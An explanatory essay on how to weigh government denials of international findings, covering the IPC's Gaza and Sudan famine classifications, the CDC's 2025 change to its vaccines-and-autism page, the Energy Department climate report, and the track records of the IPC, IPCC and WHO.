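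The available data are not enough to determine whether the threshold was crossed. Researchers could still survey families about who died in July and August 2025 and of what causes, but they would miss households in which everyone died or left.

### The second hunger survey

Two organisations ran phone surveys in Gaza in July 2025. In one, 36 percent of households in Gaza Governorate reported "very severe" hunger, and in the other 12 percent did. The famine threshold for food is 20 percent, so whether the governorate met it depended on which survey was used.

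The Committee gave both surveys the same reliability score in its annex but discussed only the 36 percent result in the main text of its report. Israel called this cherry-picking. Israel says the IPC replied on 30 August that the survey it chose was better in some respects and was the only one used in its statistical analysis. This part of Israel's complaint is justified. If the IPC had these reasons, it should have explained them in the original report, along with the lower figure.

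One survey put hunger at 12 percent and the other found three times as much, and it is still unclear which came closer to the truth. Their average, 24 percent, is still above the threshold, but averaging makes little sense when the results differ this much and no one knows why. The Committee recommended checking whether different organisations had translated the hunger questions into Arabic in the same way. It also pointed out that 87 percent of households in the governorate had a "poor" food consumption score. Israel objected that the IPC had used a cut-off designed for people who eat oil and sugar daily, which made more households look badly fed.

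### Food deliveries and prices

Israel calculated that the food entering Gaza in July 2025 came to 2,106 kilocalories per person per day, about what aid agencies plan for. It said 123,526 tons of food arrived in August, roughly twice the 62,000 tons that the Committee considered necessary each month. The Committee relied on an unpublished study's estimate that 1,394 kilocalories of food were available per person per day in the summer.

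Even if Israel's average was right, it doesn't show that everyone had enough to eat. The Committee reported that people or armed groups took most UN food from the trucks before it arrived. People in Gaza probably still ate much of that food, but it would have gone mainly to those strong enough to grab it or rich enough to buy it afterwards. An average of 2,106 kilocalories leaves very little to spare for everyone else.

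Israel also said the Committee had ignored a steep fall in prices from late July. Its own analysts, Gaza's chamber of commerce and an AI analysis of local social media all showed the same trend. The Committee did mention that flour had fallen from about $30 in June to $15 in July, and that commercial deliveries had "some impact on prices", but it gave far more space to the earlier increases. The Committee should have said more about what was happening in August.

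However, lower prices don't help people who have no money. Nearly 80 percent of households reported no income, and turning an electronic payment into cash cost up to half its value. Joyner and Scott-Turner, reporting for the BBC on 22 August, spoke to residents of Gaza who had seen more goods in the markets but found most too expensive.

Supplies were rising and prices falling by mid-August, as Israel said, and the Committee agreed in December that deliveries had picked up in early August. But malnourished children take weeks or months to recover, and food that arrived in August isn't evidence that they were well fed in July. The increase is more relevant to the IPC's projection that famine would spread to Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis by the end of September. The Committee had said that better access might prevent that spread.

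### Sources linked to Hamas

On the day of the finding, Israel's Foreign Ministry said the whole report was "based on Hamas lies laundered through organizations with vested interests". Hamas runs Gaza's health ministry and had an obvious interest in a famine finding. But the Committee used the ministry's figures mainly for deaths, where they were evidence against famine. Israel cited the same figures to argue that few people were dying.

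The Foreign Ministry's description of the report is false, because the other evidence came from elsewhere. UNRWA, Juzoor, the French branch of Doctors of the World and other aid organisations measured the children, interviewers collected the hunger data by phone, and COGAT itself supplied figures on deliveries.

Israel later made a narrower claim, that Hamas had infiltrated some of the organisations doing the measuring and that these organisations had no way of keeping Hamas members out of their survey teams. It pointed to odd patterns in the arm measurements, especially UNRWA's in Gaza City, where the results with and without an adjustment for age differed more than in any published study. Israel thought this might indicate tampering but conceded that different groups of children or inconsistent measuring could produce the same pattern. Outsiders can't test the claim without the individual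 records.

### Why there was no proper survey

Most of these disputes would have been much smaller if someone had surveyed a random sample of households. Alex de Waal, a famine expert who heads the World Peace Foundation, told the BBC that Israel refused to let humanitarian workers gather data and then complained that the data were poor.

Israel denies this. COGAT and the Foreign Ministry said that the IPC had never asked to bring in staff for a survey, and that aid workers already in Gaza didn't need permission to do one. They pointed out that researchers had managed a household survey in the winter of 2024–25 and that polio vaccinators had reached nearly every child. The Committee said that aid organisations had planned a survey during the ceasefire of early 2025 but couldn't do it before the fighting resumed.

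The Committee cited no case of Israel turning down a request for a nutrition survey, so de Waal's complaint is too strong if he meant an outright ban. But he has a point in a broader sense. By mid-August, 86 percent of the Strip was under evacuation orders or in military zones. Between 18 March and 12 July, according to UN figures, Israel facilitated only 35 percent of the aid missions that needed its coordination. Israel objected that the UN counted delays as obstruction, and that refusals fell sharply by August. Still, it is very hard to plan a random sample when families keep having to move and teams can't be sure of reaching them.

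Missing data can also prevent a famine classification, as happened in North Gaza. A government that restricts access can't reasonably treat the resulting gaps as proof that there was no famine, though the gaps don't prove there was one either.

### Sudan from 2024 to 2026

Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023. On 1 August 2024, the Famine Review Committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near El Fasher in North Darfur. The committee had more direct measurements than it would have for Gaza a year later. In January, a Doctors Without Borders survey had found a death rate of 2.5 per 10,000 people per day, above the famine threshold, though this figure was half a year old by the time of the finding. That spring, the organisation screened more than 46,000 children in the camp and found about 30 percent acutely malnourished.

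Sudan's army-aligned government denied that there was a famine. Its agriculture minister had already argued that summer that 755,000 people in Phase 5 were too small a share of the country's population to count as one. But the IPC classifies particular areas, so there could be a famine in Zamzam even if most of Sudan had plenty to eat.

On 23 December 2024, Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC and accused it of publishing unreliable reports that harmed the country's sovereignty. The next day the IPC reported famine in five areas, including Zamzam and two other camps near El Fasher. The Foreign Ministry called the finding speculative and complained that the IPC lacked up-to-date field data and had not consulted the government's experts on the final version. Data from the war zones were scarce, but the government had helped make access difficult, for instance by keeping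 the Adre crossing from Chad closed to aid for about six months in 2024.

The IPC kept working on Sudan after the break, and in November 2025 it reported famine in two towns, El Fasher and Kadugli, and a risk of famine in 20 other areas (IPC, 2025). It thought conditions in besieged Dilling were similar to those in Kadugli but, as in North Gaza, it lacked the data to classify the town. The findings came from a September analysis, and the situation in El Fasher had changed by publication because large numbers of people had fled the town in late October.

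The next alert shows that a high malnutrition rate is not enough for a famine finding. The IPC's *Famine threshold for acute malnutrition surpassed in two more North Darfur localities* reported that 52.9 percent of children surveyed in Um Baru, in North Darfur, in December 2025 were acutely malnourished, far above the 30 percent threshold. Surveyors had weighed and measured the children, which is the better method. But the alert, published in February 2026, was not a famine classification, as Geeska noted, and the IPC called for a new analysis. Gaza Governorate was classified as in famine with a much lower malnutrition rate because the Committee had also reached conclusions about food and deaths there.

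By May 2026, the IPC counted 135,000 people in Phase 5 in Sudan, down from 375,000 the previous September. It also identified 14 areas at risk of famine. Conditions then worsened again. In its October alert, the IPC reported a sharp rise in the number of severely malnourished children admitted for treatment in North and South Darfur. El Niño had brought severe drought to more than half the country, crops were failing and cereal prices were climbing. The IPC expected more hunger and deaths unless aid increased quickly, but the alert did not classify a new famine.

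### What the two governments offered as evidence

Israel made many more claims that can be checked than Sudan did. Someone with the relevant files can check what it said about the dates of the Juzoor screenings or the two hunger surveys, and at least the complaint about the surveys is fair. Sudan's government mostly objected to the IPC's procedure and to the lack of recent data. Its only numerical argument was about the share of the national population, and it did not address the areas where the IPC had found famine.

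Neither government published its own representative survey of child malnutrition and deaths in the areas concerned. Israel's best objections therefore weaken the case for famine but do not show that there was none. If all of them were right, Gaza Governorate might have belonged in Phase 4 in August 2025. People still die of hunger in Phase 4, and the IPC's first team had already concluded that the governorate was in "at least" that phase.

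### What a careful reader could say at each date

| Date | Gaza | Sudan |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The IPC projects famine in the north but has not found one | The IPC has not found famine |
| August 2024 | The IPC's June review did not find famine; the risk is high | The IPC finds famine in Zamzam camp; the government denies it |
| Late August 2025 | The IPC finds famine in Gaza Governorate with reasonable evidence, inferring the deaths; Israel denies it | The IPC's last famine projections ended in May |
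| November 2025 | There is a ceasefire; the IPC's last projection ended on 30 September | The IPC found famine in El Fasher and Kadugli in September; many people have since fled El Fasher |
| January 2026 | The IPC puts the whole Strip in Phase 4, with no famine | The IPC projected that famine in the two towns would last through this month |
| December 2026 | The IPC projects Phase 3 throughout the Strip | The IPC warns of a growing risk of famine in Darfur and Kordofan |

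November 2025 was the hardest month in which to say whether Gaza was in famine. The IPC's August finding was still the most recent, and the next classification would not be published until 19 December. But the August projection had expired and far more food was coming in, so an assistant could no longer safely say "There is a famine in Gaza." The best answer was to give the August finding with its date, mention the ceasefire, and say that no newer classification existed.

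From then on, the IPC and Israel agreed that Gaza was not in famine, but they still disagreed about whether it had been earlier. Nothing that happened after the ceasefire could settle that question, because a child who had recovered by December might still have been starving in August.

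## What if a government's own science or health agency contradicts the international body?

Few people would have asked COGAT about child malnutrition before the war in Gaza, but people all over the world did ask the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about vaccines. CDC research also helped the IPC choose the arm-measurement threshold that Israel disputes. When the CDC contradicts WHO, both sides look like experts, so an assistant can't treat the disagreement as one between experts and a politician.

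An assistant may also have picked up a rule such as "prefer official health agencies" from its training or a system prompt. For decades this rule worked well for questions about vaccines because the CDC and WHO gave nearly the same answers. The rule doesn't help when the two disagree, and it can do harm if an agency keeps its name while different people decide what it publishes.

Expert agencies can disagree for good reasons, as IARC and the European regulators did over glyphosate. A contradiction therefore does not prove political interference, and an assistant needs to look at how the agency came to change its position.

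### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The December 2024 version of CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* told parents that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" and that nobody had found a link with any vaccine ingredient.

On 19 November 2025 the CDC replaced this text. In the new version of *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency says the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not "evidence-based" because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a link between autism and the vaccines given to infants. It also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

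The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. According to the footnote, the CDC kept it because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee, Bill Cassidy. Cassidy, a doctor, had backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. for health secretary. He said that in return he had secured a promise to leave such statements on the website, KFF Health News reported.

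CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* quotes unnamed CDC officials who said that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, devised the change without input from the relevant staff. In the past, the agency had made such changes only after consulting specialists at two of its centres. Debra Houry, formerly the CDC's chief medical officer, also said that its scientists had no part in the decision, in CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, though she had resigned in August and had no first-hand knowledge of it. But Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told The New York Times that he had personally ordered the change, which confirms that it came from the department's political leadership.

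The department's spokesman, Andrew Nixon, called the new text a "common-sense update" in line with "gold standard science" and said that studies had not definitively ruled out a link. Axios (2025) reported that Nixon did not respond when asked who had been involved and why the change came when it did.

WHO's vaccine safety committee met eight days after the change. It reviewed 31 studies published between 2010 and August 2025 and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism, including those with aluminium salts or the mercury-based preservative thiomersal (spelled "thimerosal" in the US), according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). The committee had reached the same conclusion in 2002, 2004 and 2012, so WHO did not adopt this position in response to Kennedy. In December it published the 50-page review it had commissioned, WHO's *Vaccines,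 Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025), which outsiders can check.

The CDC slightly changed its *Autism and Vaccines* page in July 2026. Cassidy then agreed to support Erica Schwartz, the nominee for CDC director, although the page's main claim remained, Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*. By September, the page's footnote no longer mentioned a senator. It now says that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism and that the department will update the page as reliable evidence becomes available.

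*Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Kennedy's research into the causes of autism had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link with vaccines. President Donald Trump nevertheless ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines on 10 August and publicly blamed the shots for a rise in autism, although the order does not directly mention autism.

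These changes can mislead an assistant in two opposite ways. If its training text ended in mid-2025, it may write "according to the CDC, there is no link", which is correct about vaccines but misstates the CDC's current position. If it retrieves the current page, it may repeat the new claim because of the agency's old reputation. If a search result shows only the heading, the assistant could even attribute a position to the CDC that contradicts the rest of the page.

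### What the studies rule out

The claim that studies "have not ruled out" a link is strictly true, but it would be true of almost any proposed link, because no study can show that an effect is exactly zero. A study can put a limit on how large the effect could be, and the limit gets tighter as the number of children studied grows.

The best evidence comes from cohort studies, which follow large groups of children and compare autism rates between those who had more or less of a vaccine. The result is usually a relative risk, where 1 means the rates were the same and 1.5 means the rate was 50 percent higher among the vaccinated. Researchers also give a 95 percent interval, roughly the range of true values that would fit the data.

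Three of the largest studies used Denmark's national health records. Kreesten Madsen and colleagues (2002) and Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) compared children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine with those who had not. Niklas Andersson and colleagues (2025) studied the aluminium salts that many other infant vaccines contain. Nearly every child had received some aluminium, so the researchers checked whether risk rose with the amount.

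| Study | Children | Comparison | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | 537,303 | MMR or no MMR | 0.92 | 0.68–1.24 |
| Hviid and colleagues | 657,461 | MMR or no MMR | 0.93 | 0.85–1.02 |
| Andersson and colleagues | 1,224,176 | Each extra milligram of aluminium | 0.93 (neurodevelopmental disorders, including autism) | 0.90–0.97 |

The first study alone could not rule out an increase in risk of up to 24 percent. The second could not rule out an increase of up to about 2 percent. About 100 in every 10,000 children in the second study were diagnosed with autism, so a 2 percent increase from the vaccine would add about two cases per 10,000. The CDC's own monitoring found autism in 1 in 150 eight-year-olds in 2000 and 1 in 31 in 2022, a nearly fivefold rise that a 2 percent increase in risk could explain almost none of.

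The CDC page objects that studies like these look back at existing records, can't prove causation and may miss vulnerable children, and that Danish children follow a different vaccination schedule. The last two objections are reasonable, and an American study addresses both, at least for MMR. Anjali Jain and colleagues (2015) followed about 95,700 US children with older siblings. Around 1,900 had an older sibling with autism, which made them more likely to be autistic themselves. MMR was not associated with a higher risk even in this group, though the smaller numbers mean that the study can't rule out as small an increase as the Danish data can.

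Records can't prove causation as firmly as a randomised trial. But theunbiasedscipod's *A Comprehensive Review of the MMR Vaccine Studies* explains that a trial would mean withholding vaccines from some children, which no ethics board would allow. The CDC page also applies this standard inconsistently. It sets aside studies of hundreds of thousands of children because they are observational, then argues for more research partly because autism diagnoses and the number of childhood vaccines rose over the same decades.

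### Where the CDC's page has a point

Much of the research on vaccines and autism concerns MMR and thimerosal. *Vaccine Myth-Buster* traces the suspicion of MMR to a 1998 paper about 12 children, which the journal later retracted. Scientists have done fewer direct studies of other infant vaccines, such as the one for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTaP). In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, called the evidence on DTaP and autism "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link. A 2021 federal review found no new studies of the question.

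The CDC page quotes these reviews accurately. The old heading covered all vaccines, and a careful editor could have replaced it with something like: "Large studies have found no link between autism and MMR or thimerosal. Some other vaccines have had fewer direct studies, and there is no good evidence that they cause autism."

However, a rating of "inadequate" doesn't mean that a link is suspected. The 2012 review gave that rating to 135 of the 158 vaccine-illness pairs it examined, mostly because there were too few good studies. It found that the evidence favoured rejecting a link between MMR and autism.

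There is also indirect evidence about the other vaccines. In 2013, CDC researchers added up the antigens (substances that provoke an immune response) in the vaccines children had received by age two. Children with and without autism had received the same total amount. The new page leaves out this study, which the old page described.

The new page mentions that the Danish aluminium study found no increase in neurodevelopmental disorders overall, then highlights a 67 percent higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. The study looked at 50 conditions. Even if aluminium had no effect on any of them, we would still expect two or three to show a statistically significant result by chance, and splitting the children by year of birth makes such a result more likely. The Asperger's result may be worth following up, but it is weak evidence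 compared with the result for all neurodevelopmental disorders, which points the other way.

The page's own account shows that reviewers considered studies supporting a link between vaccines and autism and gave them little weight, which contradicts the accusation that health authorities "ignored" them. According to the page, the Institute of Medicine found one study linking DTaP with autism and discounted it because it relied on a passive reporting system and had no unvaccinated comparison group. Federal reviewers also considered a study in which newborns given the hepatitis B vaccine were three times as likely to have a parent later report autism, and judged it insufficient.

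### The Energy Department's climate report

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a report of about 150 pages that disagreed with many of the IPCC's conclusions about the harm from climate change. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five had published on climate and were well known for criticising mainstream conclusions.

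The authors accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but argued that many climate models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the US show no long-term trend, and that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. They thought warming would probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. They said official assessments had neglected such evidence, so they concentrated on it instead of trying to cover the whole subject.

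The report was right about several facts. Carbon dioxide helps many plants grow, and some recent climate models overestimate how fast the planet warms. But the IPCC had already reported both, and in 2021 it adjusted its temperature projections to account for the overestimates. It had also expressed low confidence in long-term trends for some kinds of storm. The dispute is mostly about what the report left out and whether the rest supports its conclusions.

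More than 85 climate scientists published a response of over 400 pages to the Energy Department's report in September 2025. Some researchers complained that the report had misused their work. One of them, Zeke Hausfather, had led a 2019 study that found 14 of 17 past climate projections consistent with the warming that followed, after allowing for differences between expected and actual emissions. The report used a chart from this study to suggest that projections had been too high, but left out the study's main result.

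The National Academies, a private institution that advises the government under a congressional charter, published their own assessment on 17 September 2025. They concluded that the evidence of current and future harm from human-caused greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute". Critics can fairly call the assessment quick, since the Academies had announced the project only six weeks earlier. But it went through their usual outside review and could draw on decades of published assessments.

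Wright had already disbanded the group of five in early September, after two environmental organisations sued over how the department had set it up. The public had sent in tens of thousands of comments, but the group had not issued a revised report. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views. The judge did not rule on whether the report was correct.

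### The endangerment finding

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. The EPA proposed repealing the finding on 29 July 2025 and cited the Energy Department's report, released the same day, in support.

The EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026, and health and environmental groups challenged it in court within days. But the final rule did not rely on the Energy Department's report. The agency argued mainly that the Clean Air Act had never given it the power to regulate vehicle emissions because of global climate change.

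An assistant shouldn't cite the repeal as evidence that greenhouse gases are harmless, because the EPA's final argument was about what a law allows. Courts could accept that argument in full without changing what scientists know about warming.

### US withdrawal from WHO and the IPCC

Trump ordered the US to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, criticising its handling of COVID-19 and member states' political influence over it. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice, although the US still owed about $260 million in dues. On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the IPCC, along with 65 other organisations that the administration considered contrary to American interests. The IPCC has no treaty of its own to leave, so in practice the order ends American funding and official participation.

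Neither withdrawal contains a scientific argument. A government may leave because it dislikes the cost or the politics, and leaving does not change the studies that WHO reviewed. American scientists can still work on IPCC reports if an observer organisation nominates them.

The US government's earlier agreement with the IPCC also remains on record. Its delegates took part in approving the IPCC's 2021 summary, which called human influence on warming "unequivocal". In 2017, during Trump's first term, federal agencies published an assessment concluding that human activity was "extremely likely" to have been the main cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. Anyone who now cites the US government against the IPCC has to explain why the 2025 report should count for more than the 2017 assessment.

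### Signs of a scientific revision

In October 2021 the CDC lowered the level at which it considers a child's blood lead high from 5 micrograms per decilitre to 3.5. Here too the CDC departed from WHO, which told doctors that same month to look for the source of exposure at 5 micrograms. Few people would call the CDC's change political, because it drew on new blood tests from national surveys, an outside advisory committee had voted for it, and CDC staff explained it in a signed paper.

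The lead decision suggests five things that an assistant, or anyone else, can check when an agency changes its position:

| Sign | Lead, 2021 | Vaccines and autism, 2025 | Energy Department, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Blood tests from 2015–2018 | The Danish aluminium study, which found no overall increase in risk | Mostly existing research, interpreted differently |
| Named authors | Yes | No | Yes, all five |
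| Agency experts consulted | Yes | No, according to CDC officials | Staff reviewed a draft by outside authors |
| Outside review | Advisory committee | None announced | Public comments, but the group disbanded before revising |
| Agreement with peers abroad | WHO used a different figure | WHO disagrees, and Britain's National Health Service finds no link for MMR | The IPCC disagrees, as does Britain's Royal Society |

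The CDC's autism page does badly on nearly every count. The climate report does better, because readers know who wrote it and the department asked for comments. An assistant can cite it most accurately as the argument of five critics whom the government chose. Calling it "the view of US government scientists" would be misleading, since the department brought in outsiders to write it.

### How the signs can mislead

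Named authors are the weakest of the five signs. The old CDC page had no named authors either, because health agencies rarely say who wrote their advice to parents. A name lets readers look up someone's qualifications and previous work, but a named author can still make a bad argument.

A list of references can also mislead. The CDC page cites many sources, including respected reviews, so an assistant that only counted citations would find it convincing. The assistant needs to check what the cited studies found. Reading the Danish study's main result takes a few minutes and completely changes the assessment.

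It is often hard to tell whether an agency consulted its staff. Reporters usually depend on unnamed officials, some of whom may dislike the new leadership, and Kennedy's admission was unusual. Staff can also be attached to an old position, so a minister who overrules them may occasionally be right. Consultation can also become a less useful sign over time. *Gutting CDC* (Pitney, 2026) quotes New York Times reporting that the CDC had 30 percent fewer employees in May 2026 than before the layoffs of early 2025. If a government replaces enough of an agency's experts, it can truthfully say that it consulted the agency's staff.

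The same is true of outside review, because whoever picks the reviewers can influence the result. Published comments are more useful, as they let readers see whether the authors answered the serious objections.

Agreement among agencies abroad is good evidence when each has examined the question for itself. But they often rely on the same few studies, so ten agencies that cite the Danish cohorts do not provide ten independent confirmations. An assistant can also give disagreement too much weight. In the lead example, marking the CDC down for disagreeing with WHO in 2021 would have penalised a careful decision based on newer data.

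All five signs concern how an agency reached its new position, and a badly made decision can still be correct. If Kennedy's researchers published a large, well-designed study that found a link between DTaP and autism, scientists would have to take it seriously, whoever had ordered the work, and explain why earlier studies had missed the link. Until something like that appears, the change to the CDC's page mostly reflects who runs the agency and gives an assistant almost no new evidence about vaccines.

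## How often have these bodies been right?

Nobody can give a percentage for how often the IPC, WHO or the IPCC is right. But researchers have compared some of these bodies' figures with later data, and the bodies' best-known mistakes are well documented. Governments that reject a finding usually accuse the body of exaggerating, as Israel did over Gaza and a US Energy Department report did over climate, so the direction of the errors matters as well as their number.

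### Does the IPC count too many hungry people?

Many people who use the IPC's figures think they are inflated. For *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025), Lentz, Baylis and colleagues interviewed 21 people who knew the system well. Some suspected that working groups pushed the numbers up to attract money. The IPC had asked for an evaluation in 2021, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*.

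Lentz and colleagues looked for signs of inflation in 9,394 area analyses from 2017 to 2023. They focused on the 20 percent cut-off for Phase 3, the phase that signals an urgent need for help. If working groups were exaggerating, unusually many areas should be at 20 percent or just above it. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the other results to predict how many areas should fall at each level. Areas at 15 percent were 46 percent more common than predicted, while areas at 25 and 30 percent were 15 and 19 percent less common. Working groups seem to have put doubtful cases just below the cut-off.

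For 1,849 of these analyses, the researchers also had the survey results that the working groups had used. When they averaged the hunger indicators, they got 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, while the IPC had counted 226.9 million. If the average is right, the IPC missed more than one in five of these people.

The average could be wrong. The IPC trains its analysts not to average, because a single indicator can mislead, as the food score did in Tete, Mozambique. A group that sensibly ignored a misleading indicator would appear to undercount. Lentz and colleagues tested for this by leaving out each indicator in turn, and the gap remained. The gap was also wider where the indicators disagreed more, which suggests that analysts become cautious when they are unsure. But nobody knows the true number of hungry people, so "one in five" is the difference between two estimates.

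The study is little help with famine. The researchers found no undercount at Phase 4 and above, and their sample contained only one famine. Counting deaths afterwards is a better check. The UN declared famine in parts of southern Somalia in July 2011 on the basis of an IPC analysis, and in 2013 Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated that the crisis had killed about 258,000 people. The finding was right but late, since around half of them had died before the declaration.

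Warnings are harder to check because a good one may prevent what it predicts. "If they're correct and effective, they're always wrong," Hope Michelson, who co-wrote the study, told UC Santa Barbara. The famine that the IPC projected for northern Gaza in March 2024 was not confirmed, but we can't tell from that alone whether the projection was too pessimistic or the extra food prevented the famine.

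### Projections of global warming

The IPCC has the best-tested record of the three, at least on global temperature. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with the observed temperatures, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

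A projection can fail because the model misrepresents the climate or because it assumes the wrong future emissions. To separate the two, the researchers also compared warming per unit of "forcing", the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other pollutants. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, which is the result the Energy Department's report left out. The IPCC's 1990 report assumed that forcing would grow 55 percent faster than it did, and that assumption caused most of the excess warming it projected.

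They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change at all. The IPCC's early reports scored as follows:

| IPCC report | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Second (1995) | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Third (2001) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Fourth (2007) | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The later scores cover short periods and are very uncertain. The 2001 report's true score for warming over time could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.98.

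Whether it is fair to adjust for emissions depends on the question. The adjustment is essential for testing whether climate models get the physics right. But a city that had planned around the 1990 report's unadjusted projection would have prepared for too much warming too soon.

Critics had a point for a while. *Assessing the consistency between short-term global temperature trends in observations* (Michaels and Knappenberger, 2013) found that recent trends of 5 to 15 years were near the bottom of the range that models had projected. Short trends depend heavily on the timing of natural swings such as El Niño, and the gap didn't last. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that temperatures ran a little below the average of the latest models for much of the past two decades, rose slightly above it in 2024 and matched it almost exactly in 2025. The years 2023 to 2025 were warmer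 than the central estimate of the IPCC's adjusted 2021 projection but generally within its range.

The record is weaker for local detail. *ClimateBench v2.0*, a 2026 paper on testing climate models, notes that the latest models still differ from observations in regional rainfall. An IPCC projection of global temperature therefore deserves more trust than a projection of rain in one province.

### Is the IPCC too cautious?

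In their 2013 paper *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to understate bad news. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it partly to scientific habits of restraint and partly to fear of raising false alarms. In interviews, some scientists said that attacks on colleagues had made people more careful.

Their best evidence concerned sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The 2007 report projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. That range left out the possibility that ice would flow faster from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors had no reliable way to model it. The report explained the omission, but anyone who saw only the range would have got too low a figure.

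Brysse and colleagues had only a handful of comparisons, and several used overlapping data. They also acknowledged that the 1990 report had projected too much warming. The IPCC's second report came close on sea level. It projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and satellites measured about 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. This was partly luck, because the report underestimated the water from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres and so must have overestimated something else.

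Hausfather and colleagues found that projections of global temperature were not systematically too high or too low. There is a good case that the IPCC was too cautious about ice and sea level in some reports, but not that it was too cautious about everything.

### The Himalayan glaciers and the year 2035

The IPCC's most embarrassing error was to exaggerate how fast Himalayan glaciers would melt. Its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change said the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at the same rate. Its source was a 2005 report by WWF, a conservation group, which had relied on a magazine article. The IPCC report's next sentence contradicted the claim, saying the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. Those figures apparently came from a 1996 study of all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions,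 which gave the year as 2350.

Scientific American reported that at least three reviewers, including India's government, challenged the claim before publication. Its source was a later inquiry by the InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies. Down To Earth's *IPCC in for change of climate* reports that two of the text's 18 reviewers suggested changes based on peer-reviewed studies, but the lead authors did not properly follow up.

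In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by the glaciologist V.K. Raina, who thought the glaciers would take more than 300 years to melt substantially. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed this as "voodoo science", as Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on* recounts. Around the same time Graham Cogley, a Canadian glaciologist, traced the wrong date to its source, and British newspapers picked up the story. On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that the estimate was "poorly substantiated" and that the authors had not properly applied its rules on evidence. The correction took nearly three years, although a careful reading of two sentences would have caught the problem.

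Both sides were partly wrong in 2009. India's government was right about the date, and Pachauri owed it a better answer. But Physics Today's *India denies global warming link to melting glaciers* (2009) noted that the government's paper also claimed there was no evidence climate change had shrunk the glaciers. That claim was wrong. Later satellite studies found that the Himalayas were losing ice about twice as fast after 2000 as in the previous quarter-century, with rising temperatures the most likely cause.

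### WHO and airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 WHO posted on social media: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." It told people that the virus spread mainly through droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or so, and through contaminated surfaces. It cited a study of about 75,000 Chinese cases that had reported no airborne transmission. But few investigators had been looking for airborne transmission, so the study was weak evidence against it.

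WHO's rule of thumb about droplets was also faulty. Many health authorities believed that only particles smaller than 5 micrometres could float. Aerosol physicists knew that much larger particles can stay in the air long enough for someone else to breathe them in. Historians and engineers later traced the 5-micrometre figure to older work on tuberculosis, where it described how small a particle must be to get deep into the lungs.

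Evidence against WHO's position built up quickly. At a choir practice in Washington State on 10 March 2020, one singer with symptoms apparently infected as many as 52 of the other 60 people, which is hard to explain by droplets that fall within a metre. In July Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognise airborne spread. Within days WHO said it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. Its public advice did not clearly describe inhaled particles as a main route of infection until the end of April 2021, or use the word "airborne" until that December. WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said in 2022 that the organisation should have acted much earlier.

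Some governments did better. From March 2020 Japan told people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact, because its investigators had traced many outbreaks to stuffy rooms. An assistant that always preferred WHO to a national health ministry would have given worse advice about ventilation for at least a year, although Japan wasn't denying a WHO finding.

### India's pandemic deaths

In May 2022, WHO estimated that 14.9 million more people had died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. It put India's share at 4.74 million, with a range of 3.3 to 6.5 million. India had officially reported 481,000 COVID-19 deaths, according to The Vibes' *India Health Ministry slams WHO's Covid-19 death toll report*.

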